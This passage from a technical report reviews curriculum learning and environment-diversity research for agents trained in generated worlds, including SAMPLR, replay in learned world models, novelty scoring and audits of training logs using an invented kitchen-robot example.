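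*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift and demonstrates it in two games. In one, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is right in 70% of levels and worth 3 points, while the banana is right in 30% and worth 10, so always choosing the apple earns an average of 2.1 points and always choosing the banana earns 3. A regret-based curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually right, and its agent did worse than one trained on random levels. When the researchers kept the odds at 70/30 and let the curriculum control only the rooms, the agent learned to choose the banana and solved more complex layouts.

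The other game was a car race with invisible black ice. The curriculum showed the driver less ice than random sampling did, so an auditor who expected it to favor ice because ice is hard would have guessed the direction of the bias wrong. Jiang and colleagues suggest that clear tracks allow higher scores and so leave more room for regret. On a realistic mix of tracks with about 6% ice on average, the curriculum's driver scored 543, compared with 581 for random sampling and 618 when the curriculum had no control over the ice. The gap between 543 and 581 is small relative to the variation between runs, but the gap between 543 and 618 is not.

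Their correction, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but changes what the driver learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed, redraws the hidden ice from its true distribution given what the car has experienced so far, and calculates the outcome that the driver learns from. The SAMPLR driver scored 616 on the realistic mix. On tracks with 40% ice, it scored 195, compared with 75 for the driver whose curriculum couldn't control the ice.

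The method needs a simulator that can return to an exact state and the true frequency of the hidden fact. The kitchen company could meet the first requirement by using worlds written in code. A frame-by-frame generator has no separate wetness variable to resample.

### Replay inside a learned world model

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used prioritized replay in worlds that a neural network generates. They used seven games from Procgen, a benchmark that builds levels automatically. For each game, they trained a world model on a million recorded steps from 200 levels, froze it, and trained an agent entirely inside it. The model has no list of levels to replay, so each entry in the replay buffer held a recorded starting state and the number of steps to run from it.

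Half the time, the system replayed an entry from the buffer. Otherwise it picked a starting state and rollout length at random. On unseen levels of the actual games, agents trained with the curriculum scored between 16% and 41% higher than agents trained with random selection throughout, averaged over three runs per game. In CoinRun, the curriculum began choosing much longer rollouts about four million steps into the five million steps of training, a change that would not show up in a count of starting states alone.

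The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of good starting states from that of good lengths, because the curriculum selected both. It also doesn't show how such a curriculum would work with a promptable generator, because every starting state came from recorded play. The curriculum changed how often the agent revisited known places but didn't have the model generate new ones.

Scoring starting states by surprise can also favor those where the learned model makes errors. If the model wrongly awards a point when the agent touches a wall, the reward is higher than the agent expected, and the curriculum may replay that starting state. The gains in the actual games suggest that such errors didn't dominate here. With a less reliable generator, someone should watch a sample of the most-replayed rollouts to see what causes the surprises.

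### Coverage of states and actions

CENIE, the method that Teoh and colleagues propose, measures novelty from what the agent sees and does in a world. It fits a probability distribution, a mixture of bell curves, to the agent's recent states and actions. It then runs the agent in a candidate world and calculates

$$\text{novelty} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state and action at step $t$ and $p$ is its density under the fitted distribution. A simplified version with separate situations shows how this works. If crossing open floor makes up 20% of the robot's recent experience and reversing out of a narrow gap makes up 0.1%, a kitchen with nothing but open floor scores 1.6. A kitchen where the robot spends half its time on each scores 4.3. New wallpaper can still raise the score if the state includes the camera image, so the choice of what counts as a state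 matters as much here as the choice of embedding did earlier.

The curriculum then replays worlds according to a weighted mix of novelty and regret. In tests with a two-legged walker, this mix raised coverage of states and actions from 43.4% to 55.3% for prioritized replay, and from 42.5% to 47.6% for ACCEL, a method that makes new worlds by editing old ones. Both methods also did better on most of the unseen terrains. The best walker overall came from ACCEL with novelty, although its coverage was well below that of prioritized replay with novelty.

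Teoh and colleagues calculated these percentages by reducing the data to two dimensions and counting occupied cells on a grid. The figures are useful for comparing the four runs, but 55.3% isn't the share of everything a walker could encounter. The novelty score also led ACCEL to replay harder terrain, so greater difficulty may explain some or all of its improvement.

### Auditing the training log

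The company can measure its robot's experience directly, because the training system can log every rollout. For each one, the log should contain:

- the prompt, the generator's version, and the code or video of the world
- the filter's decision and its reason, including for rejected worlds
- the curriculum's score and the probability with which it chose the world
- the version of the robot's software
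- the number of steps, the reward, and why the rollout ended
- whether the robot learned from the rollout or only took a test

The last item matters because some versions of prioritized replay use new worlds only for scoring. In the version Jiang and colleagues started from, the agent learns only from replays, so a count of all rollouts would include many that never affected it.

Weighting by time means counting steps instead of rollouts. The table shows what happens to wet kitchens in an invented log. The filter rejects half of them because the reflections look wrong, and the curriculum replays each of the rest 20 times. A rollout lasts 30 seconds in a wet kitchen, where the robot often slips, and a minute elsewhere.

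| Entry in the log | Wet kitchens | Other kitchens | Wet share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds generated | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| Worlds accepted | 50 | 9,900 | 0.5% |
| Training rollouts | 1,000 | 9,900 | 9.2% |
| Minutes of training | 500 | 9,900 | 4.8% |
| Minutes with the robot on a wet patch | 50 | 0 | 0.5% |

Dividing each share by the one above it shows which step caused each change. The curriculum raised the share of wet kitchens about eighteenfold, yet the robot spent only 0.5% of its time on wet floor. In the log, 1,000 rollouts took place in just 50 different wet kitchens. If the puddle is by the sink in all 50, the robot has practiced many times but with only one kind of puddle.

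Comparing the log with an audit sample shows the combined effect of filters, curriculum and the robot's behavior. To isolate the effect of behavior, the company can run one saved version of the robot's software in 1,000 randomly drawn kitchens and record where the robot goes. If it avoids wet floors there too, extra replays won't give it much practice on them, so the company would have to start some rollouts with the robot already on the wet patch.

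The time an agent spends in a type of world is only a proxy for what it learns there. Zhu and colleagues trained their agents with GRPO, in which an agent makes a group of attempts at each task, 16 in this case, and learns from how each score differs from the group's average. If all 16 attempts fail with the same score, the agent learns almost nothing from them. The log should therefore also record how much of the time in each type of world was spent on groups of attempts whose scores differed.

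### What SIMA 2 disclosed

SIMA 2, the most prominent agent trained in Genie 3 worlds, got nearly all its skills elsewhere. Its team trained the main agent in three research environments and seven commercial games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky, and first used Genie 3 to test it. The self-improvement experiment in Genie 3 added to this training.

*SIMA 2* names all ten environments, which is more than many developers disclose. It also says that the team filtered out low-quality recordings and reweighted the data from different environments "to optimize skill learning", but gives neither the weights nor the share of data removed. For reinforcement learning, the team kept only tasks that a person could finish within a time limit, which excludes impossible tasks and also possible ones that take longer than the limit.

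The team notes that, in the self-improvement set-up, the Gemini model that sets the tasks could use test results to build a curriculum that targets the agent's weak skills. Reconstructing the agent's experience in Genie 3 would require the prompts for the worlds, the instructions to the task-setting model, the time spent in each world and the score of every attempt. The labels "urban" for the training worlds and "natural" for the test worlds aren't enough, because an agent could spend most of its time in an urban world walking down one empty street.

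### Training on more types of environment

A log records what an agent met in training, but finding out whether a broader mix helps takes an experiment. Zhu and colleagues first found that adding types of image-based environment didn't reliably help. But every run had used 7,680 training samples, so a run with 160 types would have had only 48 per type. They then repeated the experiment with 256 samples per type. Success in familiar types peaked at 66.3% with 40 training types and fell to 42.1% with 160. In 30 types held out of training, success peaked at 36.4% with 60 training types and fell to 23.6% with 160.

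Lack of practice in each type can't explain that fall. But each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so a few troublesome types added late could have caused the fall. Adding the types in a different order might have produced a different peak.

The drop from 48.4 to 43.2 under mixed training came from a smaller test with six environments. The 48.4 includes each specialist model's score only from the environment where it trained. By the published scores, no specialist averaged more than 32.5 across all six, so the mix is still the better choice for a developer who needs one agent for all of them. When the researchers gave the same tasks as text instead of images, mixed training lowered the score by only 0.9 points, from 70.4 to 69.5. The loss from mixing therefore seems to come largely from handling the images, which an audit could not detect by counting task types.

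### Selecting environments by ability

The 30 environments that covered all 72 core abilities came from a procedure called ability-aware environment selection. For each environment, the researchers collected 40 rollouts from a weaker and a stronger model, and GPT-5 split them into abilities such as "identifying the target position". The procedure then added one environment at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

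$$\text{new abilities} - \text{redundancy} - \text{conflict}$$

An environment's redundancy is its similarity to the closest environment already chosen. The conflict between two environments is high when their gradients, the directions in which training in each would push the model's parameters, are opposed.

The table shows how a four-billion-parameter model performed in the 30 held-out environments after training on different training sets. Some of these environments require a single answer, and others require a series of actions.

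| Training set | Environments | Single-answer score | Multi-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All available | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Random | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Most varied descriptions, by embedding | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Most varied code, by embedding | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| By ability, ignoring conflict | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| By ability, full procedure | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

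When the procedure ignored conflict between environments, it produced a set that still covered all 72 abilities under the same stopping rule but scored about the same as a random set. Covering the abilities therefore contributed little by itself, and most of the benefit appeared only when the procedure also avoided environments that interfered with one another.

These results have no error bars, and the multi-step scores average only ten environments. The list of abilities came from the full pool, including the 30 test environments, which may have helped the ability-based sets. But when a model from another family trained on the selected set, it also did better than with a random set, scoring 18.3 versus 13.4 on single-answer tasks.

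Changing how the agent met the same 30 environments also had a large effect. The researchers started with easy versions and written hints, then made the tasks larger and removed the hints as the model improved. This raised the multi-step score from 12.2 to 16.8. A diversity score for the set of environment types would have been the same for both runs.

### SimWorld Studio's comparison of 1 to 30 environments

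In *SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026), a coding agent builds 3D city scenes in Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. The team trained navigation agents on between 1 and 30 generated scenes, always with 200 episodes in total. Success in unseen scenes rose with the number of training scenes, by 5.5 percentage points for the largest model. Because the number of episodes was fixed, the team attributes the improvement to the variety of scenes.

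That is the cleanest evidence here in favor of variety, but it is modest. If the test used all 329 held-out episodes and they were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two success rates near 30% would be about 7 points. Testing both agents on the same episodes would narrow that margin, while several episodes per scene would widen it.

The agents also learned in an unusual way. Their parameters stayed fixed, but they wrote notes on past episodes and looked up those from similar scenes before starting a new one. An agent with 30 scenes in memory is more likely to find a close match than an agent with one, which is a different benefit from learning a general skill. All the scenes came from five kinds of urban area, and the agent could reach each goal by a path of 3 to 20 meters, so the result concerns variety within a narrow and carefully filtered task.

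In another experiment, the system raised the difficulty whenever the agent mastered the current level. The agent reached 90% success on an outside benchmark, compared with 72% after training at one fixed difficulty and 50% without training. The 18-point gain over fixed difficulty combines the effects of training at several levels and of meeting them in a helpful order. The team also ran a version with random difficulty, which is the better control for the effect of order.

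### Whether diversity scores predict learning

A low diversity score is a good warning that a generator is repeating itself, as it was when SPADE lost its source documents. Among sets that are already varied, the scores have so far been poor predictors of how well the agent performs. One set was chosen to maximize the spread of its descriptions in an embedding and another to maximize the spread of its code, but only the code-based set clearly beat a random one. The widest coverage of states and actions didn't produce the best walker, and the SPADE run that was most diverse by one embedding left its agent worse than before.

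Measures based on the agent's behavior look more promising than those based on appearance or text, but the experiments changed too many things at once to establish this. Adding types of environment usually also changes the amount of practice on each type, the average difficulty and the chance of a conflict. Removing documents from a generator makes its worlds less varied and probably lower in quality.

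The kitchen company could test a diversity score properly by building 20 training sets with the same number of kitchens and similar average difficulty, but with scores that range from low to high. It would train a fresh copy of the robot's software on each set for the same number of steps, then test all 20 copies in the same recorded or real kitchens. With 20 sets, a correlation between diversity and performance would have to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. Güzel and colleagues needed four days on one graphics card for each training run. At that rate, the experiment would take 80 days on one card, or four days on 20.
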